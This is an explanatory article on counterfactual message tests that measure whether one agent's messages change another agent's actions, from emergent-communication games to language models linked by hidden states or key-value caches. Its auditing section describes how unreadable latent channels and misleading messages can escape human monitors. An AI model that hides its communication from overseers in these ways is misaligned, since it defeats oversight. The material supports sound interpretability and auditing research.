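# Counterfactual message interventions: measuring how one agent's messages change another agent's actions

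## Speakers, listeners and what it means for a message to have influence

A counterfactual message intervention is a test of whether a message from one artificial agent changes what another agent does. An experimenter lets the first agent produce its message, removes or replaces the message before the second agent reads it, keeps that agent's other inputs the same, and measures how much its choice of action changes. If the choice does not change, that removal or replacement made no difference in that situation, however informative the message looked. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and reward in a shared environment, developed measures of this kind in 2018 and 2019 to find out whether agents that had invented their own signals were using them. In 2026, other groups applied the test to language models that pass one another internal states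 instead of text.

### The setting

In the basic setting, a speaker observes something that the listener may not know, and the listener must act. A dedicated channel joins the two agents. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, divide each agent's possible moves into environment actions, which affect the world and the rewards, and communication actions, which have no effect except that the other agent observes them. They also attach no penalty to sending a message, an arrangement economists call cheap talk. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, follow the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin in giving cheap talk two other properties, that a message doesn't commit the speaker to any action and that the speaker can lie. A message on such a channel can change the outcome only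 by changing what the listener does, and the listener is free to ignore it.

The simplest example is the referential game. The speaker sees two pictures, say a dog and a car, with one marked as the target, and sends a single symbol. The listener sees the same pictures in random order without the mark, and both agents earn a reward if it picks the target. Success well above chance is good evidence of communication because the listener has no other way to learn which picture is the target. The evidence is weaker when agents move about in a world that both can partly see. A team may then score well because each agent acts sensibly on its own observations, even if neither agent uses the other's messages.

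A discrete message is a symbol, or a string of symbols, from a fixed alphabet whose members mean nothing when training starts. A continuous message is a vector of real numbers. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that a vector passed from one neural network to another works like one more layer of a single large network, so learning signals can flow back through it from listener to speaker. Agents built on language models typically exchange text. In *AgentsNet* (2025), a study of coordination among such models, each model exchanges messages with its immediate neighbours in a network over repeated rounds and must base its decisions on what they send. Newer systems replace text with the models' internal representations, which a person cannot read directly. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, call this latent communication. The representations may be probability-weighted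 word embeddings, hidden states (the vectors a network computes between input and output) or a key-value cache (the stored intermediate results that a language model uses to produce each next word).

Counterfactual message interventions measure changes in the listener's policy, written p(a | o, m), which is the probability that the listener takes action a given its observation o and the message m. If a listener at a fork goes left nine times in ten after hearing symbol A, then p(left | fork, A) = 0.9. The observation o must include everything else that affects the listener's choice, including its memory. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) therefore conditions on the internal state of the listener's recurrent network as well as on what the listener currently sees. Without that state, an earlier event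 that affected both the message and the action could make the message appear to influence the action when it didn't.

### Positive signalling and positive listening

For agents to communicate, the speaker's messages must be related to what it sees or does, and the listener's behaviour must respond to those messages. Lowe and colleagues call the first condition positive signalling and the second positive listening, and define both formally.

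An agent shows positive signalling if its messages over an episode, m̄ = (m₀, …, m_T), are statistically dependent on its observations ō or its actions ā in that episode. The definition does not involve a listener.

An agent with policy π shows positive listening if some message m from another agent satisfies

‖π(o, **0**) − π(o, m)‖_τ > 0,

where **0** is a vector of zeros standing in for no message, and the distance compares the courses of events that the agent's policy is expected to produce in the two cases. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, offer a simpler condition. Write m_∅ for a special silence message; the listener is listening if

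p(a | o, m) ≠ p(a | o, m_∅).

They reason that the message touches the environment only through the listener's policy, so the course of events cannot differ unless the policy does.

Lowe and colleagues concede that most agents with a channel will meet both definitions to some extent, and they treat signalling and listening as matters of degree. Cope and Schoots add a graded version, in which listening has sensitivity s if the listener's response to the actual message differs from its response to at least s other messages. Suppose a channel offers silence and the symbols A, B and C, and the listener stays inactive on silence but responds to all three symbols in the same way. When it receives a symbol, it passes the test against silence, but its sensitivity is only 1 because it responds to whether somebody spoke and not to what they said.

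None of these definitions requires the message to be true or the response to be good, so an agent that believes a false message and walks into a wall is still listening. *Emergent Language*, a survey of the field by Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), describes positive listening more loosely, in terms of how effectively a receiver uses incoming information. That brings usefulness into the concept, but it is better to measure whether a message changes the action separately from whether the change helps.

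### Why correlation is not enough

An invented game shows how signalling can look like influence. In each round, a coin toss selects one of two payoff tables, and both agents see which one. Under the "left" table, both agents earn a point if both go left; under the "right" table, they earn a point if both go right. The speaker sends A under the left table and B under the right one. The listener ignores the messages and chooses the profitable direction by looking at the table.

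| Table that both agents see | Speaker's message | Listener's action | Listener's action if the message is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A | Left | Left |
| Right | B | Right | Right |

An observer who records only messages and actions over a thousand rounds finds that A always goes with left and B with right. The speaker shows positive signalling, since its message depends on what it sees. The last column shows that there is no positive listening by the listener. The whole correlation arises because the payoff table causes both the message and the action. Lowe and colleagues trained agents in simple matrix games, and the agents ended up close to this condition.

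Some published measures of listening would fail on this game. Instantaneous coordination, which Jaques and colleagues report for their agents, measures how strongly one agent's messages are associated with another's next actions, based on how often each message and action occur together over many episodes. The invented listener would get the maximum score. Lowe and colleagues criticise the measure for missing real cases of listening but still treat a high score as sufficient evidence of listening. The invented game is a counterexample. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly uses a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it receives, and treats higher accuracy as stronger positive listening. In the invented game, the classifier would always be right. Prediction accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that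 the agents in that paper, which played a predator-prey game, were listening, though they may well have been.

More data of the same sort would not help either. Comparing the effects of A and B under the left payoff table requires rounds in which the listener saw that table and received B. The speaker always sends A under the left table, so the records contain no such rounds and someone has to create them.

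### Entropy, mutual information and Kullback-Leibler divergence

Three measures from information theory quantify these comparisons. In the example used for all three, a speaker sends messages A and B equally often, and the listener goes left with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B.

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

The example listener goes left half the time overall, so the entropy of its action is 1 bit. After message A, the odds are 90 to 10 and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits.

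Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(M; A) = Σ p(m, a) log₂ [ p(m, a) / (p(m) p(a)) ] = H(A) − H(A | M).

In the example, the mutual information between message and action is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Mutual information is zero when the two are independent. It is also symmetric, so it cannot be used to tell which variable drives the other or whether a third drives both. In the payoff-table game it reaches 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

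Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [ p(x) / q(x) ].

The divergence from the listener's overall odds of 50 to 50 to its odds of 90 to 10 after A is 0.53 bits. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Their order matters, since swapping P and Q gives 0.74 bits.

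The value 0.53 appears twice because mutual information equals the KL divergence between the listener's action probabilities after a message and its overall action probabilities, averaged over the messages. A researcher can therefore score a single message by its divergence and a whole channel by its mutual information, and the channel's score will be the average of the message scores. (Papers that use natural logarithms report nats instead of bits; one bit is about 0.69 nats.) The same formula measures correlation when the probabilities come from a log of past episodes, and causal influence when an experimenter has set the messages within a fixed situation.

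### Intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions in three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The lowest level, association, covers what one variable reveals about another when nobody interferes. The upper two are intervention and counterfactuals, which *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, illustrates with a headache. "What if I take aspirin, will my headache be cured?" is a question about an intervention. "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is about a counterfactual, because the headache has already gone and the answer depends on what would have happened to this person on this day without the pill.

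For messages, association is p(a | m), the listener's behaviour in the rounds where m happened to occur. Pearl writes an intervention with the operator "do": p(a | do(m)) is the listener's behaviour when somebody sets the message to m regardless of what the speaker saw. With the observations left at their natural frequencies,

p(a | do(m)) = Σ_o p(o) p(a | o, m).

In the payoff-table game, p(left | A) = 1 because A occurs only under the left table. But p(left | do(A)) and p(left | do(B)) are both 0.5, so setting the message makes no difference on average, and the influence suggested by p(left | A) is spurious.

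The average effect can also be zero when a message does have influence. Suppose the agents instead earn a point by going the same way under a "match" table and opposite ways under a "mismatch" table. The two tables come up equally often, and both agents see which one applies. The speaker chooses a side at random and truthfully announces it, so the listener depends on the message completely. When the message is "left", the listener goes left under the match table and right under the mismatch table, so p(left | do("left")) and p(left | do("right")) are both 0.5. The average effect is therefore zero, although swapping the message would flip the listener's action in every round. Lowe and colleagues use a version of this game, with payoffs drawn at random, to show that instantaneous coordination can fail to detect a perfect listener.

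An analyst can measure a message's influence in a particular episode by keeping the observation the listener actually had, replacing the message, and comparing the listener's action probabilities, p(a | o, m) and p(a | o, m′). Jaques and colleagues call their procedure counterfactual because they condition on the recorded situation and change one thing in it, whereas an intervention in Pearl's sense estimates a general expected effect. Counterfactual reasoning usually requires abduction, which means inferring unobserved circumstances from what happened. Jaques and colleagues can skip abduction because they built the agents, know every input and can store its value at each timestep.

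In a stricter sense, a counterfactual also takes into account the action already taken. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) writes this query as P(Y_{X=x} = y | X = x′, Y = y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y under x, given that x′ and y′ occurred. Suppose a listener goes left with probability 0.7 after message A and 0.3 after message B, and otherwise goes right. Its program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and goes left if the number is below that probability. It received A, drew 0.4 and went left. If it had received B, it would have gone right with probability 0.7 on a fresh draw, but with certainty on the same draw, because 0.4 is above 0.3. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) generates true counterfactual text by inferring the sampling noise behind an observed sentence and reusing it after the intervention. Most message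 tests instead fix the situation and compare the listener's probabilities, which removes the effect of the random draw without having to reconstruct it.

Philosophers dispute whether the upper two levels are distinct. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) reports Tim Maudlin's objection that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning, and agrees that the boundary is questionable. In message testing, how the levels are labelled matters much less than whether the experimenter averaged over situations before comparing messages or compared them within each situation, as the match-and-mismatch game shows.

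### Why a person auditing agents needs the test

People who oversee a group of agents will probably read the agents' messages. Lowe and colleagues give human monitoring as a motive for their work, since an overseer who understood the agents' language could more easily see why they act as they do. This only works if the messages affect the actions. In the payoff-table game, an auditor who decoded A as "let us go left" would have translated the message correctly but would be wrong to use it to explain what the agents did. It is even more tempting to treat language-model agents' messages as explanations because they are in fluent prose, but *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists among these agents' failures that they may ignore each other.

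People can also miss influence when they read messages. Lazaridou and Baroni describe an experiment by Diane Bouchacourt and Baroni in which agents trained to communicate about photographs did nearly as well when the pictures were random noise, so their symbols cannot have been names for dogs and cars. Other agents passed information through the number of turns they took before ending the game, whatever the messages contained. An auditor who swapped the messages' contents but kept the number of turns the same would not have detected this influence.

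Latent messages contain no text to read, so intervention is one of the few ways to study their influence. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, a 2026 paper, connects two copies of the language model Qwen3-4B through a key-value cache and uses pairs of invented episodes that differ in a single fact known only to the sender. Changing that fact shifted the probability of the receiver's target answer by 13.8 percentage points. This kind of influence depends on whether the receiver needs the message. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) applied the same intervention to five models and found that the content of the cache mattered greatly where the receiver needed the sender's private information, and had a bounded or undetectable effect where it did not. A receiver that can work out the answer from its own input is much like the listener who can see the payoff table.

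## How to intervene on a message

To intervene on a message, an experimenter needs a listener that they can run again on inputs of their choosing. Suppose a scout can see the road to the right of a junction and a driver can't. The scout sends "blocked" or "clear", and the driver turns left or right. The experimenter tests whether the scout's message affected the driver in six steps:

1. Record an episode, storing everything the driver receives at each timestep and the contents of its memory.
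2. Choose a timestep and restore the driver to its state just before it read the scout's message.
3. Replace the driver's copy of the message, leaving its observation, its memory and all other messages as they were.
4. Compute the driver's action probabilities with the original message and with the replacement.
5. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
6. Repeat with other replacements, timesteps and episodes, and average the distances.

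If the driver turns left with probability 0.95 after "blocked" and 0.20 after "clear", swapping "blocked" for "clear" moves 0.75 of the probability from left to right. In another episode, the driver may see that floodwater covers the right-hand road, and the same swap may change nothing. The experimenter measures the distance within each situation before averaging, so that opposite effects don't cancel out as they did in the match-and-mismatch game. A small sample of timesteps may miss the influence. In the experiments of Jaques and colleagues, a speaker's influence exceeded its average in fewer than 10% of timesteps.

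The experimenter should change only the listener's copy of the message. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained agents that hear an echo of their previous message and adjust their next one if the echo is wrong. Altering the echo along with the listener's copy would change the speaker's later behaviour too.

### What to hold fixed

An earlier event that affects both the message and the action opens a back-door path between them. Suppose the scout reported an obstruction a minute ago and now repeats the report. The original sighting affects the scout's current message, and it also affects the driver's current action because the driver remembers the first report. If an analyst controls for what the driver sees but not for what it remembers, "blocked" will be correlated with turning left even if the driver never reads the second report.

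Conditioning on the driver's memory, as Jaques and colleagues do, closes this path. If we write the memory separately as h, we need to compute p(a | o, h, m). In their experiments, messages reach the other agents one timestep after they are sent, so o and h must come from the timestep when the listener reads the message.

Lowe and colleagues likewise warn that the analyst must condition on every variable that can affect the listener's action. This is easy in their main experiments because each round is independent and the agents see the full payoff tables. In a second set of experiments, each agent also saw a record of both agents' actions and messages from the previous five rounds, so an intervention would have to hold that record fixed as well.

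The replacement run must start from the listener's memory as it was before the listener read the original message. A recurrent network updates its memory as it reads, so starting from the updated memory would carry information from the original message into the replacement run. The experimenter must also decide how to handle the listener's own replies. Lowe and colleagues' agents speak in turn before acting, and each agent sees all of that round's messages, so changing the first message may change the second agent's reply and then its action. Keeping the recorded reply isolates the direct effect of the first message, while letting the agent reply again also captures the effect that passes through the reply.

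With language models, the experimenter must control many more inputs. Zhang and Emu swap the message after the sender builds it and before it enters the receiver. They keep the receiver's context, model weights, prompt template and decoding procedure the same, and require that no other path between the agents changes. If the message is a key-value cache, they replace only the rows that the sender produced. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) resets teams of language-model agents and re-runs them with one message changed. It explains that such a reset is valid only if the agents read nothing beyond what the log records. A search result or a clock reading that is missing from the log could differ between the two runs and change the action.

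Several recent studies check the replay automatically. *CITECHOICE* (2026), which tests how the presentation of documents affects the sources a search agent cites, replays the whole conversation with live search turned off. Before each call to the model, a program compares the altered transcript with the original and stops the trial if they differ in anything but the declared intervention. All 452 trials passed this check. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for finding the step at which an agent went wrong, re-executes every recorded action and confirms that each observation matches the original byte for byte before changing anything.

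Zhang and Emu also test the swapping mechanism. If they mask the message entirely, swapping messages should have no effect beyond the numerical differences between identical runs. If they replace the original message with itself, the measured effect should be exactly zero. These checks would expose a coding error that disturbs the listener along with the message.

### What to put in the message's place

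The choice of replacement determines what a change in the action can show.

| Replacement | What a changed action shows |
|---|---|
| No message | The listener responds to the channel in some way |
| Zero vector or silence token | The listener distinguishes the message from a blank |
| Uniformly random symbol | The listener distinguishes the message from some other symbol in the alphabet |
| Noise with the same mean and variance | The listener responds to more than the usual size and spread of the numbers |
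| Neutral text in the same format | The listener responds to more than the arrival of a well-formed message |
| Other-episode message | The listener distinguishes the message from what the speaker sends in other situations |
| Draw from the speaker's policy | The listener distinguishes the message from others the speaker might have sent in this situation |
| Targeted substitution | The listener responds to a particular fact in the message |

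*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) applied most of these replacements to one channel. Its agents are diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. A sender compresses its internal state into four vectors of 128 numbers each, and the receiver takes these in while still revising its answer. In the simplest task, each agent held part of a chain of two to four lookup facts, so the receiver couldn't find the answer from its own facts.

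The receiver answered 72.9% of questions correctly with the real message, 8.6% with no message and 9.3% with a message from another example. Accuracy also stayed near chance when the message was replaced with zeros or with noise of matched mean and variance. The researchers then changed one of the sender's facts and passed on the resulting message. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases, and in 72.9% it chose the answer that followed from the new fact. This kind of targeted substitution gives the most specific evidence because the experimenter predicts the new action in advance. Disruption from an unfamiliar message could change the receiver's answer, but it would not explain a change to the predicted answer.

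The estimate of a message's value can vary greatly depending on what replaces it. On science questions with eight possible answers, Gazzaev and colleagues' receiver scored 72.6% without a message, 80.8% with the real one and 46.8% with one from another example. The real message was worth 8.2 points compared with no message and 34.0 points compared with the wrong one. Much of the 34.0-point difference reflects harm done by the wrong message, which the researchers deliberately took from a question with a different answer. Zhang and Emu instead choose messages from other examples that are about as long as the original, and average the results of four such messages for each case so that one odd replacement affects the estimate less.

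A blank can carry information. In Wu and Xiao's experiments with echoes, agents incur a small penalty for speaking and can choose a silence token, so a listener may learn that silence means there is nothing new to report. Replacing a message with silence would then substitute one report for another. To test whether their agents reacted to a token's content, Wu and Xiao used a "yoked" control, in which the echo carried the same agent's token from the same timestep of another episode. This control preserves how often each token appears at each timestep and breaks only the token's connection with current events.

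Replacement messages sampled from the speaker's own policy are ones the speaker might really have sent. Jaques and colleagues average the listener's policy over such messages and measure how far its policy under the actual message differs from that average. This can miss influence when the speaker always sends the same message in a given situation. If a scout always sends "blocked" when it sees an obstruction, there is no alternative to sample, so the measured influence is zero even if the driver always obeys. Replacing "blocked" with a uniformly random symbol, or with a message from an episode with a clear road, would reveal the driver's obedience.

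Researchers can also replace messages with random symbols throughout training. When Lowe and colleagues did this, the association between an agent's own messages and its actions was about as strong as in normal training (0.198 compared with 0.202 in the smallest games). The association therefore can't have arisen because the messages were useful to a listener.

For text messages, *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a study of safety in groups of language-model agents, compares three runs that branch from the same frozen history. The receiving agent gets the original message, no message, or a neutral message in the same format. Differences between the runs measure the effect of the whole message, so isolating the effect of a particular phrase would require replacing only that phrase. When a message is replaced with a blank or noise, the receiver may react simply because the replacement is unfamiliar.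 Some studies also substitute a message that the receiver generated for itself, to control for the contribution of a second agent.

### Measuring the change

Let P be the listener's action probabilities with the original message and Q its probabilities with the replacement. KL divergence, D(P ‖ Q), is the usual measure of the difference between P and Q in work that builds on information theory, including the causal influence of communication score. It becomes infinite if an action that is possible under P has zero probability under Q. Neural networks rarely output probabilities of exactly zero, but many language-model systems sample only from the most likely words, which sets the probability of all the others to zero.

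Total variation distance avoids this problem:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|.

It equals the amount of probability that the swap moves from some actions to others, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Zhang and Emu use, is also always finite. It averages the KL divergences of P and Q from their midpoint M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P ‖ M) + ½ D(Q ‖ M).

A simpler measure is the share of decisions flipped, which is how often a swap changes the listener's most likely action. The measures can rank the same swaps differently, as three invented cases show.

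| Probability of left, original → replacement | KL (bits) | JS (bits) | Total variation | Decision flipped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 → 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.30 | No |
| 0.55 → 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 0.99 → 1.00 | Infinite | 0.005 | 0.01 | No |

The largest shift in probability, in the top row, doesn't flip the decision, while a small shift around an even choice does. In the bottom row, KL divergence is infinite because an action's probability falls from 1% to zero. Total variation is the easiest of these measures to interpret when the listener has a short list of actions, and the share of flips is also useful when the listener always takes its most likely action. Jaques and colleagues keep KL divergence finite by comparing P with an average over messages that includes the original, so any action with some probability under P also has some under the average. They also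 report that their results were robust to the choice of divergence.

A receiver that writes text has too many possible outputs to list, so Zhang and Emu compare the probabilities of its first token (a word or part of a word). They also feed the receiver a fixed reference answer one token at a time and compare its predictions at each step between the two runs. Without the fixed answer, the runs would diverge as soon as they produced different tokens.

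### Listeners that sample their actions

Sometimes the experimenter can see only the action the listener samples, not the probabilities of its possible actions. Two runs may then differ by chance even if the message has no effect. A placebo test measures this chance variation by giving the listener the same message again with a new random seed. *ReplayRCA* runs the equivalent test for actions by replaying an agent's original action through the same procedure it uses for repairs.

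Chance differences can be large. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) reports running a robot-control policy three times on each simulator seed and getting inconsistent outcomes on 39% to 60% of seeds, even though the simulator was deterministic. When the experimenters also fixed the policy's random numbers, three repeats agreed on all 100 seeds tested. Success rates also drifted between rounds of testing with identical code. They spanned 14.5 percentage points, compared with the roughly nine expected from sampling alone if the runs were independent. The source of the drift is unknown, which is a reason to run placebos alongside the interventions rather than rely on an old estimate of the noise.

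It is better to measure a message's effect by running each message many times and comparing how often the driver turns left than by subtracting the placebo's flip rate. Suppose the driver turns left 70% of the time after "blocked" and 30% of the time after "clear", so the total variation distance is 0.4. Two independent runs disagree 58% of the time if one gets "blocked" and the other gets "clear", and 42% of the time if both get "blocked". Subtracting these rates gives only 0.16, while comparing left turns over many runs recovers the 70% and 30%.

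An alternative is to reuse the random numbers. The Gumbel-max method chooses each action, or each word, by adding a random number to the logarithm of its probability and taking the highest total:

a = argmax_v [ log p(v | o, m) + U_v ].

Each U_v is drawn independently from a standard Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each option is chosen with exactly its assigned probability. To find the counterfactual for one episode, the experimenter changes m and keeps every U_v. Suppose the draws are 0.5 for left and 0.9 for right. After "blocked", left scores −0.36 + 0.5 = 0.14 and right scores −1.20 + 0.9 = −0.30, so the driver goes left. After "clear", left scores −0.70 and right scores 0.54, so the driver goes right. With draws of 2.0 and 0.1, the driver would go left after either message. Over many episodes, the swap flips 40% of turns, which matches the total variation distance, and a placebo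 with the same draws flips none. With more than two actions, the share of flips can be higher than the total variation distance but never lower.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) gives counterfactual stability as a reason for choosing this method. Suppose a model samples word A when A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4. If the intervention raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, the model must choose A again, because A's total has risen and B's has fallen. If nobody stored the random numbers, the experimenter has to infer them from the recorded text, as *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* does. Many sets of numbers fit the same text, so one episode then has a range of possible counterfactuals.

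The agent's surroundings may be random too. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studied a language model that configures a mobile-phone base station. The researchers changed the user's instruction, replayed the model with its stored Gumbel draws, and trained a neural network to infer the random conditions in the phone network from the recorded episode. Over 100 test cases, the mean absolute error in predicted data throughput was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for running the whole system again with the new instruction. The replay was more accurate even though it used a simplified simulator, while the fresh run used the emulated real network.

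Reusing noise word by word can go wrong when the same words mean different things in the original and counterfactual scenes. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) describe a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In a counterfactual scene with a lion, option 2 is to face the animal. Observing "2" in the first scene makes "2" more likely in the replay, so a cautious agent appears reckless. They argue that the comparison should use the meaning of the action, such as cautious or courageous. Their method first infers the counterfactual meaning, then selects actions that fit it.

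In a test on 250 short biographies, an intervention shifted a model from writing about men towards writing about women. The most likely profession changed in 40% of cases with the word-level method and in 4% with the category-based method. The comparison favours the category-based method by design, because that method uses the original profession to generate the new text, and the test measures whether the profession stays the same. The category-based method also requires many samples and a workable set of categories.

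In a message test, the listener's observation stays fixed, so option 2 usually keeps its meaning unless the message defines the options. Differences in wording are a more common problem, because "turning left" and "I'll take the left road" are different strings but the same action. A method that biases the replayed action towards its original meaning could hide the effect that an auditor is looking for. Running the listener with each message, and grouping the outputs by meaning only when comparing them, is safer.

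### Redundant speakers and joint interventions

Suppose two scouts watch the right-hand road and both send the same warning. The driver turns left if either scout warns it and right otherwise.

| Warnings the driver receives | Driver's action |
|---|---|
| Both scouts (as recorded) | Left |
| Second scout only | Left |
| First scout only | Left |
| Neither | Right |

Suppose two scouts both warn a driver, and either warning alone is enough to determine its action. Replacing one scout's warning with "clear" has no effect, because the other warning is still there. For each message, the total variation distance between the driver's action distributions with and without the replacement is 0, and an auditor who added up these scores would conclude that the driver ignores its scouts. Replacing both warnings at once changes the action with certainty, which gives a distance of 1. The experimenter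 therefore has to intervene on both warnings together to detect their influence.

Individual scores can also add up to more than the messages' combined effect. If the driver turned left only when both scouts warned it, replacing either warning would make it turn right. Each message would score 1, for a total of 2, but replacing both together would score only 1.

A joint intervention can't replace the individual ones either. Suppose a driver turns left only when the scouts disagree. It goes right when both warn and when neither does, so replacing both messages has no effect, but replacing just one makes it turn left. An experimenter should therefore test each speaker alone and then all of them together, adding smaller groups if the individual results don't explain the joint one. Testing every possible group soon takes a lot of runs, since ten speakers form 1,023 groups.

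The same redundancy can arise with a single speaker. If a scout sends its warning twice and the experimenter replaces only the second, the driver's frozen memory still holds the first. To measure their combined effect, the experimenter must restore the driver to its state before the first warning, replace both, and let it rebuild its memory. The listener's own observation can also duplicate a message. Lowe and colleagues trained a classifier to predict an agent's action, and it did almost as well without that agent's message because the payoff tables already supplied the same information. An unchanged action in such a game doesn't show that the listener would ignore the message if it couldn't see the tables. The experimenter can test that by hiding the tables in both runs and swapping the message again.

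## The causal influence of communication score

Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication (CIC) to combine the results of message swaps in many situations into one score for the whole channel. CIC is the mutual information between the speaker's message and the listener's next action. The experimenter computes it within each situation by giving the listener every possible message in turn, then averages over situations. Jaques and colleagues developed a related measure at the same time and used it to reward speakers during training.

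### The algorithm

The algorithm takes both agents' policies, the list of possible messages and a number of test games, T. It runs as follows:

1. Set the score to zero.
2. Start a test game by generating a new state and giving each agent its observation.
3. Take a message m from the list, whether or not the speaker would have chosen it.
4. Read from the speaker's policy q(m), the probability that the speaker sends m given its own observation.
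5. Give m to the listener along with the listener's unchanged observation o, and read off p(a | o, m) for every action a.
6. Multiply the two probabilities to get the joint probability, p(a, m) = q(m) p(a | o, m).
7. Add the joint probabilities over all messages to get the listener's overall probability of each action, p(a) = Σ_m p(a, m).
8. Add (1/T) Σ_a p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) q(m)) ] to the score.
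9. Return to step 3 for the next message and, after the last message, to step 2 for the next game.

The published listing puts step 7 inside the loop over messages, but that step requires the joint probabilities of all the messages. A working program therefore has to finish steps 4 to 6 for every message before starting step 7. Step 5 is the intervention. Because the two policies give exact probabilities, the program doesn't have to sample messages or actions, and the only randomness in the score comes from the choice of test games.

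Substituting step 6 into step 8 makes q(m) cancel inside the logarithm. What remains is a KL divergence for each message, weighted by how often the speaker sends it:

CIC = (1/T) Σ_games Σ_m q(m) D( p(· | o, m) ‖ p(·) ).

For each message, the divergence measures how far the listener's policy after that message departs from its policy averaged over messages. Suppose a listener takes action 1 with probability 0.9 after message 1 and 0.2 after message 2, and otherwise takes action 2. If the speaker sends the two messages equally often, the listener takes action 1 with an overall probability of 0.55. The two divergences, in nats, are

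after message 1: 0.9 ln(0.9/0.55) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) = 0.293,

after message 2: 0.2 ln(0.2/0.55) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.45) = 0.258.

CIC is their average, 0.275 nats. With two equally likely messages and two actions, the highest possible score is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which a listener reaches if each message leads to a different action with certainty.

### Speaker consistency and instantaneous coordination

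Two older measures use the same formula but take their probabilities from records of past games. To compute speaker consistency, an analyst draws up a table with a row for each message and a column for each action. After every game, the analyst adds one to the cell for the message that an agent sent and the action that the same agent then took. Dividing by the number of games gives p(a, m), and speaker consistency is

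SC = Σ_a Σ_m p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ].

This measures positive signalling and does not involve the listener. Instantaneous coordination differs only in that it pairs one agent's message with the other agent's action.

Instantaneous coordination misses listening that depends on context because the analyst pools all the games into one table before computing it. In the match-and-mismatch game, the pooled table's four cells fill equally, so instantaneous coordination is 0, while CIC, computed within each game, is 0.693 nats. Partial cancellation also lowers the pooled score. If the match table came up in three of every four games, instantaneous coordination would be 0.131 nats, while CIC would still be 0.693.

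The pooled score can also be too high, as in the payoff-table game, where instantaneous coordination is 0.693 nats and CIC is 0. More generally, standard information measures can mislead anyone who interprets them causally when a confounder or selection bias is present (Simoes, 2024). Simoes suggests that a version of mutual information that accounted for causal structure would solve this problem. CIC is such a version for the special case in which the experimenter can run the listener on any message.

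### The matrix-game experiments

Lowe and colleagues tested these measures on pairs of agents playing matrix games, in which a table gives each agent's reward for every combination of actions. Each agent had 2, 4 or 8 possible actions and 4, 6 or 10 possible messages, respectively. In each round, the agents took turns sending a single symbol, in random order, and then acted at the same time. Their interests only partly overlapped.

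When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. In games with some common interest, each agent settled on a single action, and in purely competitive games the agents cycled through their actions. Speaker consistency was at most 0.015 in every fixed game. Lowe and colleagues reasoned that an agent facing the same payoffs every round can adapt directly to its partner's habits, so a message would reduce little uncertainty.

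They then drew new payoffs each round from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3. Speaker consistency rose to 0.187 in the two-action games, compared with 0.001 when agents sent random messages. In the eight-action games, the figures were 0.541 and 0.016. Plots of the learned policies showed one agent clearly signalling its next move. Anyone inspecting the messages would have concluded that the agents were telling each other what they intended to do.

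To test whether the signals served any purpose, the researchers retrained the agents under three altered conditions. In the first, each agent received a random symbol instead of its partner's message. In the second, they left the part of the network that produces messages untrained. In the third, they gave each agent separate networks for messages and actions.

| Training condition | Speaker consistency, 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games |
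|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Untrained message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate message network | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the messages made no reliable difference to speaker consistency in games of any size. It also had little effect on the agents' reward, which in the smallest games averaged 1.42 with scrambled messages and 1.43 with real ones.

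The separate-network condition suggests that the signalling comes from features shared between actions and messages. An agent normally uses one network, with a layer for choosing actions and a layer for choosing messages attached to the same internal features. To choose well between actions, the network must learn features that separate the situations calling for action 1 from those calling for action 2. The message layer receives the same features, so even random weights will tend to produce different messages for different intended actions. This explains why speaker consistency appeared without any training of the message layer. Lowe and colleagues say that speaker consistency disappeared completely with separate networks, but this overstates their result for the four-action games, where it was still 0.124, well above the 0.008 that random messages produced.

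An accidental correlation could still be useful to a listener, but the payoff tables made these messages redundant. The researchers used classifiers called probes to find this redundancy in both the listener's input and the last hidden layer of its network.

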